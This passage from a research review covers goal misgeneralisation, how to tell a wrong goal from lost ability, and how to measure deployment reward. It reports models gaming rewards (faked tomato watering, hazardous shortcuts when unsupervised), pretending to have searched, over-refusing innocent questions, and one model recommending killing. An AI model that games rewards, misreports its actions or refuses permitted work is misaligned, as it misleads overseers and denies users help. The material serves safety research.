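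Needless searches earned the model nothing, so it was not exploiting a flaw in the reward to score higher, though one could still blame the reward for not penalising searches. When Yang and colleagues deducted half a point for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the needless searches almost disappeared. They also largely disappeared when only 70% of the training questions with the formatting cue were factual, though not at 80%. The effect occurred only with search, which the model had learned to use well, and similar cues for the Python interpreter had little effect. Each condition had a single training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

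A language model can also pick up keys it doesn't need. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to find its way across a grid that contained a key but no door. It picked up the key in 17% of runs and reached its destination in 98.9%. In another grid, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67% of the time. It succeeded in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when the researchers removed the key. The researchers had not trained the model on this task, so the result shows an attraction to keys but not which part of training produced it.

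#### Always option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a close language-model counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into four-option questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, with the correct answer always at A. They trained other models on the same questions with the options shuffled. As Mishra and colleagues point out, this is goal misgeneralisation rather than the reward hacking in the paper's title, because every reward was correct.

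On 135 new questions with shuffled options, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. It got 26% right, compared with 67% when trained with shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B got 31% right, compared with 82%. Both did little better than random guessing, which would get about 25%. A model that always chooses A could hardly do much worse, because it is right whenever the answer is A. Larger Qwen models mostly kept their accuracy, although they had received the same rewards.

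Some of the models could still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B worked out the correct answer but selected a wrong option on about 66% of questions, according to ratings by another language model. A stricter check, based only on the last number in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19%. In one case the model correctly calculated a price difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, and then chose A.

The habit of choosing option A also carried over to career advice. Mishra and colleagues offered a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when killing was option A, and never when it was option B. After 200 further training steps with shuffled maths questions, the model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A. This was a single prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.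 Qwen2.5-1.5B had not come to prefer killing, but its advice would still have left anyone who followed it worse off.

#### Same questions, different labels

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with a correct reward can drive a model's accuracy to zero. The researchers first taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters about equally often. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The questions are identical apart from the label.

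The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Acting as Alice earned reward on these questions and acting as Bob did not, so training made the model act as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero, because Alice refuses them. This is worse than guessing but the same as doing nothing, since a refusal gives the user no answer.

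In another version, the characters gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Training on one label again reduced performance on the other. A wrong answer and a refusal both score zero for accuracy, but a user who trusts a wrong answer may be worse off than one who gets no answer. Barzdukas and colleagues built the bad behaviour into the model before applying the correct reward. They offer the result as proof that such a failure is possible, but it does not show how common the failure is.

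### The results by severity

The order within each group of the table is approximate, because the experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | Result | What the performance fell below | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with no unknowns | One needless question before the answer | Best attainable | Shah and colleagues |
| Key without a door | Useless key picked up in 17% of runs | Best attainable | Arghal and colleagues |
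| Web-index tag on maths problems | Searches in 40.1% of cases, little change in accuracy | Best attainable | Yang and colleagues |
| Monster Gridworld | Too many shields, too few apples | An agent trained in longer games | Shah and colleagues |
| Keys and Chests | Time lost on useless keys, some chests unopened | Best attainable | Langosco and colleagues |
| Maze with moved cheese | Mouse went to the corner | Best attainable; zero was the minimum | Langosco and colleagues |
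| CoinRun | Agent usually ran past the coin | Best attainable; zero was the minimum | Langosco and colleagues |
| Correct answer always at A | 26% right, compared with 67% after shuffled training | Best attainable; about level with guessing | Mishra and colleagues |
| Identical questions with label B | Accuracy fell from 40% to zero | Guessing; level with doing nothing | Barzdukas and colleagues |
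| Tree Gridworld | Almost no reward after the trees were gone | Probably a random policy; level with doing nothing in score, but not in trees | Shah and colleagues |
| Spheres with an anti-expert | Strongly negative score | A random policy and doing nothing | Shah and colleagues |

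## How can a wrong goal be told apart from a lack of ability?

A mouse that never reaches the cheese may have been heading somewhere else or may have been lost. It scores zero either way, so researchers cannot tell from the score which failure occurred. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test based on how a system behaves, and Shah and colleagues proposed one based on how easily developers could get it to do the right thing.

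### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour: that it is an agent, or that it is a device. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed the method in *Agents and Devices* to calculate how likely it is that a given system is an agent. A device follows a rule that links what it observes directly to what it does, while an agent chooses whatever actions serve its goal. Any system can be described in either way, but one description is often much simpler. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground, because that goal doesn't explain why the path curves. A neural network that plays Go is simpler to describe as an agent, because its goal is just to win, while the rule would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

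Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did at each step. The method starts with a set of possible goals R and a set of possible rules d. Each goal and each rule has a weight w, called its prior, which states how plausible it was before anyone saw the behaviour. The agent mixture and the device mixture are then

P_agent(τ) = Σ w(R) × P(τ | R), summed over all goals R

P_device(τ) = Σ w(d) × P(τ | d), summed over all rules d

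The agent mixture is the average probability that a system pursuing one of the goals would have behaved this way. The device mixture is the same average for a system following one of the rules. Langosco and colleagues define a policy as having misgeneralised its goal if it earns a low reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. A goal gains weight when it makes the trajectory more probable, so the calculation also shows which goals fit best.

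A simple case shows why purposeful behaviour stands out. Suppose a system takes 20 steps on a grid, and each step is the only best move towards a certain square. An agent with that goal and an error rate of ε makes the best move with probability 1 − ε. The error rate is unknown, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1, which gives the path a probability of 1/21. If there are 100 equally plausible goals, this goal alone contributes 1/2,100 to the agent mixture. A device that moves at random in four directions would produce the same path about once in a trillion attempts. A device with a rule such as "keep going straight" may do better, since it could reproduce much of the path.

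### A test on a grid

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a grid of 20 × 20 squares. They did not train any agents for this. They wrote out four kinds of trajectory, each starting from a random square:

- In the training case, the system took the shortest path to a fixed goal.
- In the wrong-goal case, the researchers moved the goal, but the system still took the shortest path to the old position.
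- In the lost-ability case, the system knew only one memorised route. It moved at random for 50 steps unless it came across that route, which it then followed.
- In the robust case, the researchers moved the goal and the system took the shortest path to the new position.

The two middle columns of the table give negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation. The last column assumes that agents and devices were equally likely to begin with.

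| Trajectory | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training case | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost ability | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the wrong-goal trajectory, a difference of about 16 in log probability means that the agent mixture makes the behaviour several million times more probable than the device mixture does. The evidence for the lost-ability trajectory is much weaker, at about 14 to 1 in favour of a device, and neither explanation fits that trajectory well. Fifty random moves in four directions have a negative log probability of 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69, so the device mixture did about as well as assuming random moves.

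The test classifies both the wrong-goal system and the robust system as agents with near certainty. Only the reward distinguishes them, and the definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward has to be. The test therefore detects whether a system is pursuing a goal, but someone still has to decide whether the result was bad.

### What the verdict depends on

Whether a system is classified as an agent or a device can depend on the prior. Orseau and colleagues examined a path on which the system headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. When the agent mixture allowed only one goal per trajectory, the path scored 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device (lower is better), so it looked more like a device's. When they allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent score improved to 30.3, and the path looked more like an agent's. Langosco and colleagues used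 the version without goal changes, which might misclassify a system that switches between goals as one that has lost its ability.

Orseau and colleagues also examined a system that moved along walls. A rule for turning when a wall was in front explained its path far better than a goal of avoiding walls (20.1 against 45.6). The coin-game agent's habit of running right could also be a rule of this sort. Langosco and colleagues calculated the mixtures only for their grid, so their definition has not settled the question for the coin game, which made the problem well known.

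They acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They could list every square on the grid as a possible goal, but nobody can list every goal that an assistant might have when it arranges someone's social life. The set of rules is also a problem. If it includes all computer programs, some of them will plan towards goals, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a fixed amount of extra complexity.

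Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that one cannot work out from behaviour alone both what an agent wants and how good it is at getting it. The paper is about machines that infer human preferences, but the argument applies equally to people who infer a machine's goal. For any behaviour and any goal, one can invent a planner that would produce that behaviour from that goal. A mouse that runs to the corner may be a good planner that wants the corner, a bad planner that wants the cheese, or a planner that wants to be anywhere but the corner and always picks the worst action for its goal.

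Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the observer knows what the mouse would do in every situation, so watching it in more mazes does not help. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. One very simple explanation is that the mouse wants to do exactly what it does. Another reverses both the goal and the planner in a sensible explanation, which adds almost no complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must make assumptions about goals or planning that cannot come from observation.

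Langosco and colleagues' calculation assumes that an agent makes the best move except for random slips. This is reasonable for a simple grid, but it leaves out systematic incompetence. Suppose a policy always misreads the goal's position by three columns and walks straight to the wrong square. The agent mixture would explain each path well, so the calculation would count an error of perception as a wrong goal.

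### Whether the system could easily do the right thing

Developers can change a system as well as watch it, and Shah and colleagues base their definition on this. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there much faster than it could learn the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting the model's instructions or training it on a small amount of extra data. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without any tuning.

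These terms make the definition of goal misgeneralisation more exact: in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require the model to be capable of the intended task. A mouse that ran expertly to the corner, but would need almost all its training again to recognise cheese anywhere else, would have misgeneralised its goal under this definition but would lack an ability under Shah and colleagues' definition.

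It is unclear how quick the tuning has to be, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. They illustrate the difficulty using the flight-booking assistant, assuming that changing its three weights counts as quick tuning. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because the right weights would make it do so, but not the flight with the least daytime travel, because it has no measure of that. A neural network has no such short list of meaningful numbers to adjust. A large model may also learn a new task from a handful of examples, which makes it hard to tell whether tuning revealed an ability or created one.

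In their main examples, Shah and colleagues rely mostly on abilities the system visibly keeps. The sphere-visiting agent still finds its way around obstacles, and Gopher still does the sum once the user has answered its needless question. This evidence is usually convincing, but the intended task may need abilities other than those the system kept. To do well with a bad guide, the sphere-visiting agent would have to detect its losses and explore alone. Its inputs include its recent reward, but that does not prove it could quickly learn to use it.

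Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a more practical check in their mazes. They tested their agents in ordinary levels, and also scored them by the proxy goal in levels where the two goals diverged. No agent had trained on the proxy score, and a high one meant that the agent had not simply got lost. In Keys and Chests, where the proxy was harder to define, they counted the keys an agent was carrying. There were at most three chests to open, so an agent with more than three keys had collected too many.

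The check can also detect a real lack of ability. In one experiment, agents trained only in levels with many keys and few chests did poorly when keys were scarce, which they had never encountered in training. However, the check requires a candidate proxy. A system that competently pursues a goal nobody has thought of would score badly on every measure and look incompetent.

### One agent, two proxies

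All these tests treat a system as if it had one goal, but the coin-game agent has two parts that learn together. The actor chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates help to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues examined these estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin, and found that they were much higher at the end of a level but that the coin made no discernible difference. Like the actor, the critic had not learned to value the coin properly.

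The actor and critic had also learned different proxies, moving right for the actor and being at the wall for the critic. In training, the coin lay next to a wall at the end of the level, so an agent could have learned either one. To tell the two apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through, so an actor that followed the critic should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. But the agent went through and kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall.

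We can still say what this agent does, because only the actor chooses its moves. But a researcher who examined only the critic would have named the wrong proxy. Correcting the critic might not be enough either, since an actor can learn its own proxy even when the critic values the right thing. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone will become weaker evidence as systems become more capable, since a system with a wrong goal may behave well because that is useful to it. The permeable wall case suggests that examining a system's internals will not necessarily reveal its goal either.

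### Repeated and scattered errors

Researchers can also give a system the same task many times. A system with a wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, whereas a confused one should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0, and a model whose error comes only from variance scores 1.

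The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because long attempts were much less consistent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

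In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. They learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably, which is closer to a lack of ability than to a wrong goal.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurement supports this only in part, because a model can be biased without having a wrong goal. For example, a model that has learned a false fact will repeat the same mistake every time without pursuing anything. High variance is therefore fairly good evidence against a stable wrong goal, but high bias could come from either a wrong goal or a learned mistake. The researchers also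 chose tasks with clear right answers and, in their view, no serious flaw in the training objective. They warn that where the objective is flawed, bias could become the main source of error.

### When the feedback is unclear

Even a clearly competent system can be impossible to diagnose if nobody knows what its training rewarded. For example, when asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT gave advice. OpenAI put the same question to GPT-3, the model it had turned into InstructGPT, and GPT-3 continued with similar questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT answered fluently, so it did not lack the ability, but either its goal or the feedback used to train it could have been wrong.

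Whether InstructGPT misgeneralised depends on how OpenAI's raters would have reacted if it had politely declined. If they would have preferred a refusal, the feedback was correct and the model misgeneralised, but if they would have preferred the harmful advice, the model did what the feedback encouraged. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that the ratings were probably quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. If so, the feedback may not have consistently rewarded either response.

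No test of the finished model can show whether it has a wrong goal or lacks an ability. Developers could show that InstructGPT was able to refuse by tuning it to do so, but they would still not know what its raters had taught it. Keeping the ratings would help, but only for questions the raters saw.

### Outside toy settings

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubts that a wrong goal is distinct from a lack of ability in practice. Her review for the research group AI Impacts draws on published work and six interviews with researchers who study this risk. She points to the skin-lesion program that associated rulers with cancer. A doctor would consider the program bad at detecting cancer, even though it may be very good at detecting rulers. She argues that if a wrong goal usually shows up as poor performance, developers are unlikely to deploy systems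 whose goals are badly wrong.

She also objects that the experiments show only behaviour, so nobody knows whether these systems have goals at all. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of Shah and colleagues' paper, said much the same in one of the interviews: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

In reinforcement learning, Langosco and colleagues can separate an agent's understanding of how its environment works from the goal it pursues there. They consider this difficult for systems that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns agents that set themselves intermediate targets, gives a reason to expect overlap even in reinforcement learning. To reject a bad target, such an agent has to judge whether and how it could reach that target, which is itself an ability.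 Better judgement therefore reduces both the pursuit of wrong goals and failures of ability.

The quick-tuning test offers a partial answer. Developers could retrain the lesion program on a small set of images without rulers. If it soon recognised cancer well, it already had most of the necessary ability but had been using it on the wrong feature. If it needed as many images as a new program, it had never learned to recognise cancer. Results between these two may be hard to classify.

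Hadshar's argument about deployment depends on how developers test. If the test images come from the same clinics as the training images, they contain the same rulers, so the program passes and developers would notice its poor performance only after release. Hadshar herself suggests that it may not matter whether the systems really have goals, because a capable system that behaves as if it had a wrong goal is misaligned in practice. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only such behaviour. Brown and Young found consistent preferences in their agents, which also makes it useful to speak of goals, regardless of what is inside the agents.

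Hadshar's complaint about thin evidence has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems at the time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that many of the examples use very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. But a model that can explain the mistake may still make it. For example, the model that worked out the correct price difference still chose option A. Such an explanation is evidence of ability, so if the model then acts otherwise, a lack of ability is a less likely cause.

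### What the diagnosis is good for

The diagnosis mainly helps developers choose a repair. When the sphere-visiting agent followed a bad guide, its original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn whom to follow. That training would not help the same agent when its view is upside down, because it would then need practice with altered views. Averaging several answers can reduce scattered errors. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. A model that always chooses A would still choose A however many answers were averaged. Averaging is also impractical for many real-world actions, because nobody can undo them and try again.

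Some repairs work only if the system can tell that its behaviour is unwanted. Shah and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal workings, or using other models to point out flaws in what it does. Either method might expose a system that knowingly misleads its users, but not one that is merely mistaken, because it has no knowledge of its error to find. Developers who cannot tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability could keep several models that all fit the training data and ask a person whenever the models disagree. This guards against both failures, but the person may have to answer a great many questions.

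Whether a failure came from a wrong goal or a lack of ability does not determine whether anyone was harmed. Gopher had the wrong goal, and the only effect on its user was one extra message. A system with the right goal but unreliable control of heavy machinery could kill someone. If the lesion program misses a cancer because there was no ruler in the picture, the patient is equally ill whether we say that the program was looking for rulers or that it could not recognise cancer. To know whether the program did harm, we would have to know whether a doctor working without it would have found the cancer.

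## How is the gap between expected and realised reward measured?

The gap is usually measured as the shortfall, which is expected reward minus realised reward. A large shortfall does not show that a policy chose bad actions, because the forecast may have been too high, or deployment may have brought harder situations in which no policy could have earned much more.

### Three parts of the shortfall

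Four numbers, all measured by the intended goal, separate these explanations. The values here are invented.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Average reward the designers expected | 0.92 |
| True training value | Average reward the policy would earn over endless further situations like those in training | 0.90 |
| Best attainable | Average reward the best possible policy would earn in deployment | 0.85 |
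| Realised reward | Average reward the policy obtains in deployment | 0.60 |

The shortfall is 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32, and it splits into three parts:

(forecast − true training value) + (true training value − best attainable) + (best attainable − realised reward) = 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.25

The three parts add up exactly to the gap because the two middle quantities cancel. The first part is the optimism in the forecast. The second is how much harder deployment is than training, and it is negative if deployment is easier. The third is regret, averaged over deployment. Either a wrong goal or a loss of ability would increase the regret.

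The middle part includes any shortfall the policy already had in training, so it doesn't measure difficulty alone. Suppose the best possible policy would have earned 0.95 in training. The best achievable reward then fell by 0.10 in deployment, and the policy's regret rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

The best attainable reward also depends on what the policy can observe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that averaging regret over situations gives the same result as comparing average returns, provided the policy can tell which situation it is in. If Alice wants a restaurant half the time and a video call the other half, and her assistant cannot tell which, the best return in each case is 1 but no assistant can average more than 0.5. Designers who compare the assistant with a perfect score would blame it for 0.5 of lost reward that it could not have avoided.

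For most real tasks, nobody knows the best attainable reward. Designers can still estimate the optimism, but they can't separate the other two parts, which add up to 0.30. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a predictive model's extra error without using the best attainable reward. It attributes the error to hard cases that were already common in training, changes in how features relate to outcomes, and cases that were rare or absent in training. If the skin-lesion program had seen few images of cancers without a ruler, its errors on such images would belong to the last group.

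### Optimism without a wrong goal

Suppose developers train three versions of a policy, test each one and release the version with the highest score. If they use that score as the forecast of its reward after release, the forecast will probably be too high. Every test score is partly luck, and the highest-scoring version is more likely than the others to have had good luck. This happens even if each test is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the resulting shortfall can be substantial.

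In their simplest case, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is on average 0.85. The same effect can account for all the optimism in the example above. Suppose each version truly succeeds in 90% of situations and the developers test each in 150. The standard error of each score is then about 0.024, so the winning score is on average about 0.85 × 0.024 ≈ 0.02 too high, which gives a forecast of 0.92.

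The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one is then chosen more often. But it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the true values are one standard deviation apart. *WingBench* (2026) notes that the overestimate grows with the number of candidates and the variance of the errors, so a developer who picks the best of several hundred versions should expect a larger overestimate.

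Selection can make measured reward too high even with a single candidate, if developers keep it only when it seems to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by an amount equal to the measurement noise. Such a change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. If the amount is 1 point, the measurement in those cases is on average 1.53 points too high, so the loss looks like a gain of about half a point.

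Developers can remove this bias by testing the winner again in new situations. Smith and Winkler instead propose Bayesian methods, which move each estimate towards the value expected before the test, and move noisier estimates further.

Fresh data may not help if the forecast comes from a model of what would happen, because the optimiser can pick the option the model is most wrong about. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate on past data, the past treatments were random and the analysts hold back separate data for checking. The treatment the model ranks highest is predicted to achieve nearly as much as the best treatment could, but it actually achieves nothing.

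### Tests under deliberate shift

An ordinary held-out test uses new situations of the same kind as those in training, so it can correct the optimism but can't measure the other two parts of the shortfall. To measure those, designers have to deliberately change something in the test situations, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun.

Such a test shows how well a policy does in the changed situation, but forecasting its overall reward also requires knowing how common that situation will be. Suppose the policy in the example earns 0.90 in familiar situations and 0.15 in unfamiliar ones. If 40% of deployment is unfamiliar, its overall reward is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. Designers who had measured both rewards correctly but expected only 10% of deployment to be unfamiliar would have forecast 0.825.

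OpenAI researchers tried to get the frequencies right by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), they took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes.

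When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where it could be compared with tests built from prompts known to cause trouble, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well overall.

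The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, so that users' requests could not explain any difference. Most of the largest errors remained, which suggested that they came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools worked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

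Rates of misbehaviour also changed during a single release, typically by more than they differed between one release and the next. Any figure for realised misbehaviour or realised reward therefore needs a stated period.

Simulation is weakest for rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from smaller tests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But old conversations may never prompt the failures that come with a new model's added abilities.

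### Estimates from logged data

Designers can sometimes estimate how a new policy would have done from the records of an old one. The standard method, importance weighting, counts each record more heavily if the new policy would have made that choice more often than the old one did:

weight = probability of the choice under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose an old assistant picked at random, offering Alice a restaurant table with probability 0.8 and a video call with probability 0.2. A new assistant would offer each with probability 0.5. Suppose also that the log contains 100 meetings.

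| Offer | Times offered | Times it suited Alice | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 80 | 60 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 37.5 |
| Call | 20 | 18 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 45 |

The estimate for the new assistant, made without trying it on Alice, is (37.5 + 45) / 100 = 0.825, compared with 0.78 for the old one.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 100² / 156.25 = 64, so the 100 records give about the same precision as 64 equally weighted ones.

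The same method can correct for a change in situations if each situation's weight is its share of deployment divided by its share of the log. Suppose 40% of deployment will take place in a pandemic, but only one of 1,000 logged meetings did. That meeting gets a weight of 400 and contributes 40% of the total weight. If the policy succeeds in 90% of the other meetings, the estimate is about 0.94 if the pandemic meeting went well and about 0.54 if it did not. If the log contains no pandemic meetings, there is nothing to weight. *DOLCE* (2025) explains that such gaps can cause a bias that no reweighting removes, because the data contain no information about rewards there. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely to escape notice in situations missing from the log.

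Weights become still more uneven when a policy makes many decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses hospital records in which doctors chose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. A three-day stay contains 18 such decisions. If a new policy were 1.5 times as likely as the doctors to make each choice recorded for a patient during that stay, the patient's record would get a weight of 1.5¹⁸, or nearly 1,500, so a few patients can determine the estimate.

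Records contain outcomes only for treatments that patients received, so a policy that maximises predicted value tends to choose treatments whose predicted value nobody can check. Pei and colleagues limit this by having a model choose only among treatments proposed by a language model that imitates doctors. They estimate that this policy would beat the doctors by 0.214 on their reward scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The interval does not account for the possibility that the assumptions behind the estimate are wrong, and no patient has yet received a treatment chosen by the policy.

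Long texts are even harder than long hospital stays, because two language models rarely write the same answer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts. Importance weighting identified the better of two policies only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because the log contained too few answers of the kind the new policies tended to give. The effective sample size did not reveal this problem, since adjusting the weights had raised it from under 1% of the records to over 80%. In a simulation in *OTROPE* (2026), methods that combine weights with a predictive model also did poorly when the overlap between policies was small.

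Landesberg and Narayan did much better, at 94%, when they had each policy write new answers and scored those. This is easy to do with a chatbot in a laboratory, but not with a policy that treats patients, because the designers wanted to assess the risk of running the policy before they ran it.

### Staged release and randomised comparison

Eventually designers have to measure the realised reward in deployment. They can limit the risk by releasing the new system to a small share of users and adding more if the results are good. If they choose the first users at random and leave the others with the old system, any difference between the groups beyond chance is due to the new system.

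Chance can considerably affect the gap measured in a small first stage. If a policy truly succeeds in 60% of tasks, the rate measured over 100 tasks will usually lie between about 50% and 70%. With a forecast of 0.92, the measured shortfall could therefore be anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.42. Over 10,000 tasks, the margin of error shrinks to about one percentage point. Comparing two groups of 100 tasks is less precise than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain, and a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Detecting rare harms requires far larger groups. If none of the first 1,000 users suffers a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

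Simulation can reduce the number of versions that customers have to try. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tested 29 configurations of a customer-service agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations, then gave the chosen one to some of its customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, but any change in their satisfaction score was too small to distinguish from chance.

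The comparison measures how much better the new system is than the old one. It measures the distance from the no-deployment baseline only if the comparison group has no system. It also covers only the conditions that existed during the trial, so Alice's restaurant-booking assistant could have passed every stage of a release in 2019.

### When the recorded reward is itself a proxy

All these methods require someone to measure reward against the intended goal, but logs often record something easier to count. Suppose the booking assistant's expected reward is 0.92 and its log, which counts confirmed meetings, gives an average of 0.88. If the average under the intended goal is actually 0.60, the recorded shortfall is 0.04 instead of 0.32. More data would make the 0.88 more precise but would not correct the error.

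Designers can check a small sample more carefully. If they investigate 200 meetings and find that the true reward was on average 0.28 lower than the recorded one, they can correct the recorded average from 0.88 to 0.60, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Asking Alice is not enough, because if the assistant has misled her about vaccines, she might report that the dinner suited her perfectly. The check has to use what she would have chosen if correctly informed.

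Landesberg and Narayan apply this idea to language models that grade other models' answers. They use a small set of expensive, trusted ratings to correct the cheap grades, then test whether the correction still works for each new policy. It worked for three of the policies but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose corrected grades were too high by 0.31. Without correction, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs. The trusted ratings came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap grader can match an expensive one, but it doesn't show whether either matches what users want.

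Two graders can disagree even about whether an answer is good or bad. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), language models trained largely for harmlessness learned to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The grader used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different grader penalised them. Designers who used only the training grader would have measured an improvement.

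#### Observed and hidden reward in grid games

Researchers can record both rewards exactly in simulated games. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, give the agent an observed reward and keep a second, hidden score for what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* presents these games as text to four language models. Each model played 100 games of each kind, with at most 50 steps per game. The table gives some of the average scores.

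| Game | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a hazardous square, and the observed reward includes a penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. In Tomato Watering, an agent can earn observed reward by making dry plants look watered.

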